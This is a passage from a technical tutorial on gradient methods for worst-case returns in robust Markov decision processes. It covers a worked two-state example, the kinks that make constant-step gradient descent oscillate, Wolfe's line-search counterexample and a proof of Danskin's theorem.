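# Gradient methods for the worst-case return in robust reinforcement learning

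## Robust decision problems and the worst-case return

Robust reinforcement learning deals with sequential decision-making when models are unreliable. The planner specifies a set of plausible models of how the world responds to actions, scores each policy by its worst return across the set, and looks for the policy with the best score. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the problem back to 1973, though the field only became active in the mid-2000s.

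Gradient descent is the obvious method for the search, since people use it to train large policies in ordinary reinforcement learning. It starts from some policy and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the score falls fastest. But the worst-case score may not have a gradient at every policy. As the policy changes, a different model can become the worst one, and the score may have a kink where the switch happens. We then need a substitute for the gradient, and some reason to believe that the policy the method settles on is good.

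### Markov decision processes

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states and actions. At each step the decision maker sees the current state s, picks an action a, incurs a cost c(s,a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a random next state s′. In inventory control, an old example, the state is the stock on the shelf, the action is the size of the order, the cost covers storage and lost sales, and random demand determines tomorrow's stock. The transition kernel P gives the probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. Since the costs are known, "model" refers only to this kernel.

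A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. The policy is memoryless, meaning that these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the time step or earlier events. Much of the literature calls such a policy "stationary". In optimisation, that word also describes a point where no small permitted change improves the objective to first order, so "memoryless" is less ambiguous.

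Later costs count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ) = 10. Writing c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on for the costs at successive steps, the return of policy π under model P is the expected discounted total

J_P(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where the first state comes from an initial distribution μ. A low return is good here. Grand-Clément and many others maximise rewards instead, which flips the signs and swaps the maxima and minima.

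Three more quantities do most of the work in the theory, and all of them depend on both π and P. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s onwards. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the same cost when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. The two determine each other:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a),

Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

For a fixed policy and model these are linear equations, so on a small problem a computer solves them exactly. The third quantity is the occupancy measure d(s), the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s:

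d(s) = (1−γ) Σ_t γᵗ Pr(state s at step t).

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to one. Grand-Clément leaves it out, so formulas in different papers can differ by this factor.

### Optimising against the worst model

In practice, an estimate of P comes from a finite record of past transitions and contains errors. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023) starts from the observation that such errors often lead to policies that perform poorly once deployed. The return depends on the entries of P through the inverse of a matrix, so good performance under the estimate is weak evidence of good performance under a slightly different kernel. A search over policies also tends to favour those whose return the estimate overstates.

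The robust approach replaces the estimate by an uncertainty set 𝒫 of plausible models (Wang and colleagues, like many authors, say "ambiguity set"). A simple choice is every kernel whose entries all lie within some ε of the estimated ones, with a smaller ε for transitions that the data cover well. The worst-case return of a policy is then

Φ(π) = max over P in 𝒫 of J_P(π),

and the task is to minimise Φ over memoryless policies. If 𝒫 is compact, meaning closed and bounded, some model attains the maximum. Any such model is a worst-case model for π, and there may be several.

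If the true kernel lies in 𝒫, the policy's expected cost is guaranteed to be at most Φ(π). If 𝒫 is built from data by a procedure that captures the true kernel with probability 95%, the bound holds with probability at least 95%. However, this guarantee requires the planner to be cautious, and a set that is too large makes the planner guard against implausible models. The shape of the set matters here as much as its size.

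### Rectangular and non-rectangular sets

We can think of the worst case as set by an adversary who sees the policy and then chooses the model. Rectangularity specifies which choices the adversary may combine.

In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the next-state distribution separately for each state and action. The ε-interval set above is one example. In a smaller example, a traveller can cross a river by bridge or ferry, and each route has a delay probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The adversary can set both probabilities to 0.3, so the traveller faces a 0.3 chance of delay under any policy.

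In an s-rectangular set, the choices are separate across states, but the set may link the actions within one state. Suppose a storm is over either the bridge or the ferry route, so the delay probabilities for the two are (0.3, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.3), but never (0.3, 0.3). A traveller who always takes the bridge has a worst-case delay probability of 0.3, while tossing a fair coin to choose the route lowers it to 0.2 under either model. So the best policy may have to randomise, which is never necessary in an MDP with one known model. Wang and colleagues describe this adversary as choosing without observing the action.

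Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. The non-rectangular sets that matter most here are those that link different states. If the traveller reaches a second river later in the day, under the same storm, the adversary cannot put the storm over the bridge at the first river and over the ferry at the second, even if that would hurt the traveller most. Similarly, in Grand-Clément's example, an unknown number p governs the transitions out of one state and a number p′ governs those out of another. The set is s-rectangular if p and p′ can vary independently, but not if they must be equal. A short list of simulators that differ in several states is also usually non-rectangular, since a rectangular set would have to contain every state-by-state combination of them.

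Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, also use a less familiar condition, r-rectangularity. There every next-state distribution is a known weighted average of r unknown distributions,

P(s′|s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) w_i(s′),

and the adversary chooses w₁, …, w_r independently of each other. This covers all sa-rectangular sets and can link different states through the shared w_i. Neither it nor s-rectangularity contains the other.

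### Dynamic programming, and the case for gradients

For an s-rectangular set one can solve the problem state by state. The robust Bellman equation is

v(s) = min over π(·|s) of max over P(·|s,·) of Σ_a π(a|s) [c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)].

The right-hand side depends on the policy and the model only through their parts at state s. So the planner can start from any guess for v, solve one small minimax problem per state, use the solutions as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it at least a hundredfold. Rectangularity guarantees that the adversary's choices at each state combine into a kernel in 𝒫. In the two-river example the combined kernel might not be in 𝒫, and v would then be only an upper bound on the true worst-case cost.

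Dynamic programming handles the rectangular cases, but gradient methods can handle larger policies and more general uncertainty sets. The equation above needs a number for every state, which is impractical when there are millions of states or a neural network replaces the table. Wang and colleagues point out that policy gradient methods scale to such problems by adjusting the policy's parameters directly. Gradient methods also don't need the uncertainty set to have a product structure. They need only a worst-case model for the current policy and the gradient of the return under that model. With a finite list of models, the worst case is easy to find by solving the linear equations once per model and keeping the largest return. Kitamura and colleagues name finite sets as the standard case where gradient-type methods apply and dynamic programming generally does not. However, being able to compute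 gradient steps doesn't guarantee that they lead to a good policy, and for some of these sets even an approximately optimal policy is computationally hard to find.

### The gradient for one fixed model

Fix a model P and treat the probabilities π(a|s) themselves as the variables, which the literature calls the direct parameterisation. The policy gradient is

∂J_P(π)/∂π(a|s) = d(s) Q(s,a) / (1−γ).

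When the policy puts slightly more weight on action a in state s, each visit to s adds a little more of Q(s,a), the cost of taking a and of everything that follows. The expected discounted number of visits is d(s)/(1−γ), and the derivative is the product of the two. Because the probabilities in a state must sum to one, extra weight on one action comes out of the others, so only differences between action values within a state affect the direction of the step. After a step, the weights may no longer form probability distributions, so the method projects them onto the nearest ones that do.

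J_P is not convex in π, and gradient descent on a non-convex function can in general stop at a poor local minimum. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that with a single model this does not happen, provided that μ gives every state positive probability. To state the result, let the stationarity gap G(π) be the largest first-order decrease that any change of policy offers:

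G(π) = max over π′ of Σ_{s,a} (π(a|s) − π′(a|s)) ∂J_P(π)/∂π(a|s).

It is zero exactly at the stationary points, constraints included. In the cost version that Kitamura and colleagues use, the theorem then reads

J_P(π) − J_P(π⋆) ≤ G(π) / ((1−γ) min_s μ(s)),

where π⋆ is an optimal policy. The name for this property is gradient dominance. If the gap is zero, so is the distance from the optimum. If the gap is merely small, the constant matters: with ten equally likely starting states and γ = 0.9 it is 100, so a gap of 0.001 certifies a policy to within 0.1.

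The idea of the proof is to compare two weighted sums. By an identity known as the performance difference lemma,

J_P(π) − J_P(π⋆) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s d⋆(s) Σ_a π⋆(a|s) [V(s) − Q(s,a)],

where d⋆ is the occupancy measure of the optimal policy, while V and Q belong to the current one. The bracket is the saving from taking action a once in state s and then going back to π. So if π is worse than π⋆, some state must offer an action with a positive saving. The stationarity gap adds up the best available savings in each state, but weights them by d(s), the visits of the current policy. Full support of μ forces d(s) to be at least (1−γ)μ(s), which is positive everywhere, and so a saving in any state shows up in the gradient. A stationary policy has no savings left in any state, and then the identity leaves no room for a better policy. The argument leans on having one kernel behind both sums.

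Without full support the conclusion fails, because the gradient carries no information about what to do in states the policy never visits. Agarwal and colleagues show that rarely visited states can cause the same problem. Their example is a chain of H + 2 states with discount factor γ = H/(H+1), where the agent starts at one end and the only reward is at the other. If H is large enough and the policy moves towards the reward with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient has norm at most (1/3)^(H/4). At H = 600 this bound is less than 10⁻⁷¹, so gradient steps of any ordinary size would leave the policy practically unchanged, even though its return is at least 75 below an optimum that cannot exceed 601.

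The inequality above applies only to the direct parameterisation. With a softmax policy, the usual choice in practice, each derivative carries an extra factor π(a|s), so a nearly deterministic policy can perform badly and still have a tiny gradient.

### A two-state example

An appendix of Kitamura and colleagues contains an instance small enough to work through by hand. There are two states and two actions. The process starts in s₀, which costs nothing. State s₁ costs 1 per step, and there is no way out of it. (Their text gives s₀ a cost of 1 as well, but their formulas require 0; with a cost of 1 in both states every policy would have the same return.) The two models disagree about which action is safe:

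| Model | Action a₁ in s₀ | Action a₂ in s₀ |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | stay in s₀ | move to s₁ |
| P₂ | move to s₁ | stay in s₀ |

Since choices in s₁ make no difference, one number describes a policy: the probability p of taking a₁ in s₀. The value of s₁ is 1/(1−γ) under either model. Write J₁(p) for the return under P₁. From s₀ the process stays put with probability p and moves to s₁ with probability 1−p, so

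J₁ = γ [p J₁ + (1−p)/(1−γ)].

Collecting the J₁ terms gives (1−γp) J₁ = γ(1−p)/(1−γ), and therefore

J₁(p) = γ(1−p) / ((1−γ)(1−γp)).

Under P₂ the actions trade places. The equation becomes J₂ = γ [p/(1−γ) + (1−p) J₂], with the solution

J₂(p) = γp / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γp)).

The worst-case return Φ(p) is the larger of the two. At γ = 0.9:

| p | J₁(p) | J₂(p) | Φ(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
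| 0.1 | 8.90 | 4.74 | 8.90 |
| 0.25 | 8.71 | 6.92 | 8.71 |
| 0.4 | 8.44 | 7.83 | 8.44 |
| 0.5 | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| 0.6 | 7.83 | 8.44 | 8.44 |
| 0.75 | 6.92 | 8.71 | 8.71 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 8.90 | 8.90 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

A planner who trusted P₁ would set p = 1 and expect no loss, but would incur a loss of 9 if P₂ were true. The robust choice is p = 1/2, which gives a loss of 8.18 under both models. This reduces the worst-case loss by only 0.82, and increases the loss by 8.18 if P₁ is true.

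The set {P₁, P₂} is s-rectangular, since the models differ only in s₀. It is not sa-rectangular, because the next state after a₁ determines the next state after a₂. In the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains both models, the adversary could send both actions to s₁. Every policy would then have a worst-case return of 9, regardless of p.

Dynamic programming solves this instance without gradients, but only among memoryless policies. At p = 1/2 the robust Bellman equation in s₀ is v = 0.9 (v/2 + 10/2), which again gives v = 8.18. A decision maker with memory could toss a coin at the first step and, if still in s₀ afterwards, repeat the same action forever. The cost is then 4.5 under either model, because the decision maker learns from the first move which model is true. Grand-Clément uses a similar two-model instance to prove that memoryless policies can fall short, and shows that the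 shortfall disappears once the s-rectangular set is convex as well as compact. Convexity would let the adversary here use the even mixture of P₁ and P₂, under which the decision maker learns nothing from the first move and every policy has a cost of 8.18.

The policy gradient formula is easy to check on the same numbers. Under P₁ the expected discounted number of visits to s₀ is 1/(1−γp), and the two action values there are γJ₁(p) for a₁ and γ/(1−γ) for a₂. Raising p moves weight from a₂ to a₁, so the slope is the number of visits times the difference of the action values:

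J₁′(p) = (γJ₁(p) − γ/(1−γ)) / (1−γp) = −γ/(1−γp)².

Differentiating the formula for J₁ directly gives the same answer. The slope of J₁ is negative for every p, so with P₁ alone gradient descent moves p to 1, the optimum for that model. With P₂ alone it moves p to 0. At p = 1/2 the slopes are −2.98 under P₁ and +2.98 under P₂, and Φ has a kink there.

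## Where the worst-case return has kinks and how gradient descent fails there

In the two-state example, the kink is at p = 1/2, where the worst-case model switches. Below that point Φ equals J₁, which falls as p grows, and above it Φ equals J₂, which rises. The two returns are equal at the switch, so Φ is continuous there, but its slope jumps from −2.98 to +2.98.

The same thing can happen in any number of dimensions. Suppose two models tie as the worst case for a policy π, and every other model gives a strictly lower return. If the policy moves slightly in a direction u, the return changes at rate a under the first model and at rate b under the second. Φ equals the larger of the two returns, so it changes at rate max(a, b). In the direction −u, the returns change at rates −a and −b, so Φ changes at rate max(−a, −b) = −min(a, b). If Φ had a gradient at π, its rates in opposite directions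 would be negatives of each other, so max(a, b) would equal min(a, b), which means a = b. A tie therefore produces a kink unless the two returns change at the same rate in every direction the policy can move.

### When a switch leaves no kink

If a policy has only one worst-case model, Φ has a gradient at that policy, equal to the gradient of the return under that model. For a finite list of models, this is because a small enough change of policy can't make any other model the worst case. In the sa-rectangular version of the traveller's problem, one model is the worst case for every policy, so Φ is as smooth as the return under that model.

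Ties are also harmless when the tied models have equal gradients. Suppose two next states have identical costs and identical transitions out of them. If the adversary shifts probability from one to the other, the kernel changes but the return of every policy stays the same. Such a problem can have infinitely many worst-case models and no kink.

Making the uncertainty set convex doesn't generally remove kinks. If we add all mixtures of P₁ and P₂ to the two-state example, with weight λ on P₁, the probability of staying in s₀ becomes λp + (1−λ)(1−p), which the adversary minimizes. For p other than 1/2, the minimum is at λ = 0 or λ = 1, which are the original two models, so Φ is unchanged.

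Rectangularity doesn't remove the kinks either. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study an sa-rectangular set in which the adversary chooses the next state with a small probability R and otherwise leaves the transition unchanged. The adversary's best choice is the state with the highest expected cost. Their gradient formula has a term for what happens after the adversary forces a move to that state, and this term can jump when a different state becomes the worst. Wang and colleagues show that this problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor, so kinks in the objective don't prove that a problem is hard.

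### Why the best policy often sits on a kink

Overton (2016), in *Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Optimization*, notes that any function whose slopes are locally bounded has a gradient at almost every point, so a program that evaluates the gradient at a random point will almost certainly avoid the kinks. However, local minimisers are not random points, and Overton adds that such functions often have no gradient there.

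Suppose the best policy π⋆ has a single worst-case model P, and every state has positive starting probability. Then Φ and J_P have the same gradient at π⋆. Since π⋆ minimises Φ, no permitted change of policy lowers J_P to first order. For a fixed model, gradient dominance makes every such policy globally optimal, so π⋆ is the best policy for P, and ordinary non-robust planning for P could have found it.

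If the robust policy is a compromise, meaning that it is suboptimal for each of its own worst-case models, it must therefore lie at a kink. People have the most reason to want a robust policy when it is such a compromise, as p = 1/2 is in the two-state example.

### Gradient descent on the two-state example

Wang and colleagues write that gradient descent on Φ is in general not possible, because Φ is not differentiable. One can certainly run it, though. At each policy, find the worst-case model, take the gradient of the return under that model, and step against it. Here is what happens from p = 0.4 with a constant step size of 0.1. (The variable is p itself; a projected step on the two action probabilities moves p half as far, so the equivalent step size there is 0.2.)

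| Step | p | Worst-case model | Slope of Φ | Φ(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | P₁ | −2.20 | 8.44 |
| 1 | 0.620 | P₂ | +2.08 | 8.48 |
| 2 | 0.412 | P₁ | −2.27 | 8.41 |
| 3 | 0.639 | P₂ | +1.98 | 8.52 |
| 4 | 0.441 | P₁ | −2.48 | 8.34 |
| 5 | 0.689 | P₂ | +1.74 | 8.61 |
| 6 | 0.515 | P₂ | +2.83 | 8.23 |
| 7 | 0.232 | P₁ | −1.44 | 8.74 |
| 8 | 0.376 | P₁ | −2.06 | 8.49 |

The policy is almost optimal at step 6, but the next step moves it further from 1/2 than at any earlier point in the run. Φ averages 8.46 over the first 15 steps, slightly worse than at the start.

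Running longer doesn't help. If q is the smaller of p and 1−p, the slope of Φ has size

|Φ′(p)| = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9q)²,

which is 0.9 at q = 0 and grows to 2.98 as q approaches 1/2. Every step therefore moves p by at least 0.09, and a sequence that always moves by at least 0.09 can't converge to anything. What the run does is stay in a band. A step from just below the kink ends at most 0.298 above it, and the same holds in reverse, so p ends up between 0.202 and 0.798, where Φ can be as high as 8.78. Starting exactly at the optimum is no protection. A program that breaks the tie in favour of P₁ goes straight from 0.5 to 0.798.

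A smaller step size narrows the band in proportion. With a step size of 0.01, the policy ends up between 0.470 and 0.530, where it keeps oscillating with Φ at most 8.27.

These failures don't depend on the structure of MDPs. Dwork, Tsao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounds on the Distance of Subgradient Trajectories to the Optimal Set* that gradient descent with a constant step size on |x| can alternate forever between two points on either side of zero.

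### The guarantee behind a constant step size

Why does anyone expect a constant step size to work? The usual justification is the descent lemma. If f is ℓ-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved, then

f(x − η∇f(x)) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − ℓη/2) ‖∇f(x)‖².

The step has length η‖∇f(x)‖, so the gradient at its end differs from the gradient at its start by at most ℓη‖∇f(x)‖. The average difference along the step is at most half of that, which gives the ℓη/2 in the formula. Any constant step size below 2/ℓ lowers f at every step unless the gradient is zero. If f is bounded below, it can't keep falling by a fixed amount, so the gradient must tend to zero.

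Wang and colleagues show that the return under a single model meets the condition with ℓ = 2γA/(1−γ)³, where A is the number of actions. For two actions and γ = 0.9, ℓ is 3,600. The maximum over models, Φ, doesn't meet the condition for any ℓ. Its slope changes by about 5.95 between 0.5 − h and 0.5 + h, however small h is, so the change per unit of distance has no upper limit.

The kink, not too large a step size, causes the failure in the table. On the half of the range where each return is the worst case, its slope changes at a rate of at most 9.74, so by the lemma any step size below 0.205 would be safe there. The run used 0.1, and half of its steps still raised Φ. A smaller constant step size delays the failure until the policy is closer to the kink, but preventing it requires a step size that shrinks during the run.

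### A small gradient as a stopping test

Standard software stops when the norm of the gradient falls below a tolerance. This makes sense on a smooth function, because the gradient approaches zero as the iterates approach a minimiser. In the two-state example the norm never falls below 0.9, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the program would run until it hit its iteration limit, even if it came very close to the optimum.

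The test can also mislead. In this example, the slope is steepest next to the best policy and flattest at the two worst policies, p = 0 and p = 1. Choosing the iterate with the smallest gradient from the table would select p = 0.232, which has the highest worst-case return of the nine.

That reversal comes from the shape of these particular returns, but the loss of information is general. The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, however close x is to it. Asl and Overton (2017), in *Analysis of the Gradient Method with an Armijo-Wolfe Line Search*, conclude that on nonsmooth functions the norm of the gradient gives no useful information about, for example, the distance to a minimiser. A usable stopping measure must also account for the slopes at nearby points, as the gradient of the Moreau envelope does.

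### Line search and Wolfe's example

The obvious fix is an exact line search, which moves along the negative gradient to the lowest point on that line, so Φ never rises. The two-state example has only one line, so the first search ends at the minimum, p = 1/2.

With two variables it can fail completely. Philip Wolfe published the classic example in 1975, and Chen (2019), in *Subgradient methods*, gives it in this form:

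f(x₁, x₂) = 5 √(9x₁² + 16x₂²) if x₁ > |x₂|,

f(x₁, x₂) = 9x₁ + 16|x₂| if x₁ ≤ |x₂|.

The function is convex, so it has no bad local minima. It has no lower bound, because it equals 9x₁ when x₂ = 0 and x₁ is negative. Its kink is the half-line where x₂ = 0 and x₁ ≤ 0.

Start at (16/9, 1), where f = 33.3. The gradient there is (12, 12), so the search runs along the points (16/9 − t, 1 − t). Minimising 9(16/9 − t)² + 16(1 − t)² gives t = 1.28, and the new point is (0.498, −0.28). This is the starting point with the sign of x₂ flipped and everything multiplied by 0.28. The new gradient is (12, −12), and by symmetry the next search does the same again:

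| Step | x₁ | x₂ | f | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.778 | 1.000 | 33.33 | 16.97 |
| 1 | 0.498 | −0.280 | 9.33 | 16.97 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.078 | 2.61 | 16.97 |
| 3 | 0.039 | −0.022 | 0.73 | 16.97 |

The iterates zigzag and converge to the origin, which is not optimal, since moving left from there lowers f at rate 9. The method does not reach the origin in finitely many steps, and f is differentiable at every point it visits. The steps shrink so fast that their total length is only about 2.5.

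The objective falls by 72% at every step of this run, which looks like textbook convergence to zero. The only sign of failure is the gradient norm, which stays at 16.97.

Steepest descent often fails even when the function is bounded below. *A nonsmooth nonconvex descent algorithm* (2019) uses a version with an extra term −x₁⁹ for negative x₁, which has a unique minimiser at (−1, 0) with value −8. Steepest descent still often converges to the origin, where the value is 0. Exact line search alone does not explain the failure. With exact line search, the iterates may also fail to converge on smooth convex functions, as *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization* (2020) shows, but the function values still converge at a known rate.

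Wolfe's example doesn't cover the inexact line searches used in practice, but an example from Asl and Overton does. In its two-variable form, the function is a|x₁| + x₂. Their line search accepts a step only if it meets both the Armijo and Wolfe conditions. The Armijo condition rules out steps that are too long by requiring the value to fall by at least a fraction c₁ of what the initial slope predicts. The Wolfe condition rules out steps that are too short by requiring the slope along the line to become sufficiently less steep. On this function, a step meets the Wolfe condition only if it crosses the kink at x₁ = 0, so the iterates change sides every time, and the Armijo condition then makes the steps shorter and shorter. If a is greater than both 1 and √(1/c₁ − 1), the steps have a finite total length and the iterates converge to a point on the kink, although the function falls without limit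 as x₂ decreases. When c₁ = 0.1, this happens for any a above 3 and any starting point off the kink.

BFGS, which rescales the gradient using how it changed over earlier steps, is a partial exception in practice. Lewis and Overton (2012), in *Nonsmooth optimization via quasi-Newton methods*, found that it almost always reached stationary points on nonsmooth functions, at a steady rate. Theory does not yet fully explain this success, which Gebken (2025) still calls surprising. But when Yu, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2008), in *A Quasi-Newton Approach to Nonsmooth Convex Optimization Problems in Machine Learning*, ran the limited-memory version with an exact line search on a standard classification problem, it failed after three iterations on one dataset. They warn against using a smooth optimiser on the assumption that kinks are too rare to matter. That seems right to me as a default for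 worst-case returns too, where the method also has to keep the policy a valid set of probabilities.

### Recognising a kink in a training run

With constant steps, the clearest sign of this failure is that the same two or three models keep alternating in the log of worst-case models, as P₁ and P₂ do in the table. The worst-case return stops improving and fluctuates around some level, and the gradient norm stays about the same. Logging only the worst-case return would miss most of this, so it helps to also record which model is worst and the returns of the models closest to it.

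The step size sets the level of the plateau. For a convex function with gradients of norm at most L, Chen shows that constant steps of size η eventually bring the best value found to within L²η/2 of the optimum. Dwork and colleagues add that the run reaches any error above that level in finitely many steps but may then move away again. Φ is not convex, so the formula is only a rough guide for worst-case returns. In the two-state example with a step size of 0.1, the formula gives 0.44, and the measured excess averaged 0.28 across the first 15 steps.

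Sampling noise affects the loss in a similar way to a kink. When a program estimates gradients from simulated trajectories, a constant step size also leaves the loss on a plateau, and a smaller step size also lowers that plateau. So cutting the step size, which most people would try first, doesn't distinguish noise from a kink. Averaging the gradients over many iterations doesn't either, because the positive and negative slopes at a kink cancel over time just as random errors do.

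A better test is to freeze the policy and estimate the gradient repeatedly with fresh samples. If noise is the problem, the estimates scatter around one mean, which is small near a stationary point, and a batch 100 times larger cuts the scatter by a factor of ten. Near a kink, the gradient stays large even with larger batches, and the estimates may fall into two groups. At p = 0.515 in the example, the two returns differ by only 0.09, so a program whose return estimates are less accurate than that will often pick the wrong worst-case model. Its slope estimates would then be around +2.83 or around −3.13, with nothing in between. Computing the gradient separately for each candidate worst-case model can confirm a kink, which is present if the models have nearly equal returns and large, opposing gradients.

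Gradient descent can also oscillate for reasons other than kinks. A step size too large for the curvature causes oscillations even on a smooth function, but then the worst-case model can stay the same throughout, and with a small enough constant step the gradient shrinks toward zero. Wang and colleagues warn that an inaccurate search for the worst-case model can also cause oscillations. To check for this, one can hold the policy fixed, solve the inner problem more precisely, and see whether the chosen model changes.

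The same instability occurs when training neural networks for the worst-off group in a dataset. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each iteration. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) instead weights all groups, gradually shifting weight towards those with high losses, and describes this change as important for stability.

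## Computing a slope at a kink with Danskin's theorem

When two models tie as the worst case, Φ changes in each direction at the larger of their two rates. Danskin's theorem extends this rule to infinite uncertainty sets and lets a program compute a usable slope at a kink from a single worst-case model.

The theorem comes from military planning. *The directional derivative* (Danskin, 1967), a chapter of a book on weapons allocation, studied functions of two variables, one of which is a point in a compact set. An article by Danskin from the year before describes a defender who must build installations "in concrete" long before a battle, against an attacker who will know exactly what they are. Danskin wrote that such problems required "a new kind of derivative". The planner in a robust MDP is in the same position as the defender, because the adversary sees the policy before choosing the model.

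### The theorem and its conditions

For a direction u, let Φ′(π; u) be the rate at which Φ changes as the policy moves from π along u:

Φ′(π; u) = lim of [Φ(π + tu) − Φ(π)] / t as t falls to 0.

Only positive t count, so the rates along u and −u need not be opposites. Write ∇J_P(π) for the gradient of the return with respect to the policy, and ⟨g, u⟩ for the sum of the products of the entries of g and u. Suppose that

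- the uncertainty set 𝒫 is compact, and
- J_P(π) and ∇J_P(π) are continuous in π and P jointly, meaning that they converge whenever the policy and the model converge together.

Then

Φ′(π; u) = max of ⟨∇J_P(π), u⟩ over the worst-case models P for π.

At p = 1/2 in the two-state example, the larger rate is +2.98 whether p rises or falls, so Φ rises in both directions.

A finite MDP always meets the continuity condition. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the entries of π and P, and a discount factor below 1 keeps the denominator away from zero. The ratio is also defined slightly outside the set of policies, so the theorem covers policies that give some actions probability zero. The remaining condition is that the uncertainty set is compact, and Wang and colleagues note that virtually all uncertainty sets in earlier work are. A finite list of models is always compact. *The Differentiability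 of the Upper Envelop* (Yu, 2012) shows that, for such a list, each return only needs to have directional derivatives.

### Proof

This argument is a simplified version of Yu's. It bounds the quotient [Φ(π + tu) − Φ(π)] / t from below and above and shows that the two bounds meet.

For the lower bound, take any worst-case model P for π. Then Φ(π) = J_P(π). At π + tu a different model may be the worst, so Φ(π + tu) ≥ J_P(π + tu). Subtracting and dividing by t gives

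[Φ(π + tu) − Φ(π)] / t ≥ [J_P(π + tu) − J_P(π)] / t.

As t falls to 0, the right-hand side tends to ⟨∇J_P(π), u⟩. This holds for every worst-case model, so the rate of change of Φ is at least the largest of these values. The argument so far has not used compactness.

For the upper bound, choose step lengths t₁, t₂, … that fall to 0 and along which the quotient tends to its largest possible limit. Let P_n be a worst-case model for the policy π + t_n u. Then Φ(π + t_n u) = J_{P_n}(π + t_n u), while Φ(π) ≥ J_{P_n}(π), because P_n need not be the worst model for π. So

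[Φ(π + t_n u) − Φ(π)] / t_n ≤ [J_{P_n}(π + t_n u) − J_{P_n}(π)] / t_n = ⟨∇J_{P_n}(π + r_n u), u⟩

for some r_n between 0 and t_n, by the mean value theorem.

Because 𝒫 is compact, some subsequence of the models P_n converges to a model P̄ in 𝒫. Along this subsequence, the policy π + r_n u converges to π, so by joint continuity the right-hand side tends to ⟨∇J_P̄(π), u⟩.

It remains to check that P̄ is a worst-case model for π. For every P in 𝒫 we have J_{P_n}(π + t_n u) ≥ J_P(π + t_n u), and in the limit this becomes J_P̄(π) ≥ J_P(π). The upper bound is therefore one of the rates in the theorem's maximum, and so it can't exceed the lower bound. ∎

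### What goes wrong without the conditions

The set of models in the two-state example is no longer compact if we keep P₁ but replace P₂ with an infinite list of slightly milder models Q₁, Q₂, …. Under Q_n, action a₁ stays in s₀ with probability 1/n, whereas under P₂ it never does. At p = 1/2 the return is 8.02 under Q₁₀ and 8.17 under Q₁₀₀, and it stays below 8.18 for every n. P₁ is then the only worst-case model, so the theorem's formula implies that Φ falls at rate 2.98 as p increases, but Φ actually rises at that rate. For any p above 1/2, the returns under the Q_n come arbitrarily close to J₂(p), so Φ, now the least upper bound of the returns, is the same function as before. The proof fails at the step that requires the limit of a sequence of models to be in the set, because the Q_n converge to P₂, which is not in the set. Adding P₂ restores both compactness and the formula.

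Yu also gives a version without compactness. It replaces worst-case models with sequences of models whose returns approach Φ(π), and takes the largest limiting rate among them. Q₁, Q₂, … is one such sequence at p = 1/2 and gives the correct +2.98. This version requires a stronger condition on the returns, whose difference quotients must converge uniformly across all models.

Continuity of the gradient can fail even when the set is compact. Let y range over the interval from 0 to 1, and let

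f(x, y) = x²y / (x² + y²), with f(0, 0) = 0.

This function is continuous. At x = 0, every y ties for the maximum, with value 0, and every slope in x is 0, so the formula gives a rate of 0. But for small x ≠ 0, the best choice is y = |x|, and the maximum is |x|/2, which has a kink at 0. The slope along y = x stays at 1/2 as x approaches 0 and is 0 only at the limit point. In an MDP with γ = 1, the denominator of the return can reach zero, so continuity is no longer guaranteed.

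The returns themselves may have kinks, for example when the policy is a neural network with piecewise linear units. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a general version of Danskin's theorem for functions that are only locally Lipschitz, meaning their slopes are locally bounded.

### Does Φ have subgradients?

The usual substitute for a gradient at a kink is a subgradient. Definitions of the term differ, which is why the literature appears to disagree about whether Φ has any. Wang and colleagues write that it has none, since Φ is neither convex nor concave, while Kitamura and colleagues use a different definition and analyse subgradient descent on the same function.

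A convex subgradient of Φ at π is a vector g with

Φ(π′) ≥ Φ(π) + ⟨g, π′ − π⟩ for every policy π′.

A convex subgradient of Φ at π defines a linear function that touches Φ at π and never goes above it. In the two-state example, Φ has gradient −1.50 at p = 0.25. This is the only possible slope, since a line with any other slope would cross the graph. The tangent falls from Φ(0.25) = 8.71 to about 8.34 at p = 1/2, which is above the true value of 8.18, so no convex subgradient exists at p = 0.25. The same is true at every p strictly between 0 and 1 except 1/2, because J₁ and J₂ both curve downwards.

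The remark is too strong even for convex subgradients. At p = 1/2, every slope between −1.64 and +1.64 gives a line that stays below Φ. More generally, zero is a convex subgradient at any globally optimal policy. Non-convexity implies only that Φ has no convex subgradient at some policy. If Φ had one at every policy, it would be the maximum of the corresponding linear functions, and so convex.

A Fréchet subgradient has to support the function only locally, and only up to an error smaller than first order:

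Φ(π′) ≥ Φ(π) + ⟨g, π′ − π⟩ − o(‖π′ − π‖),

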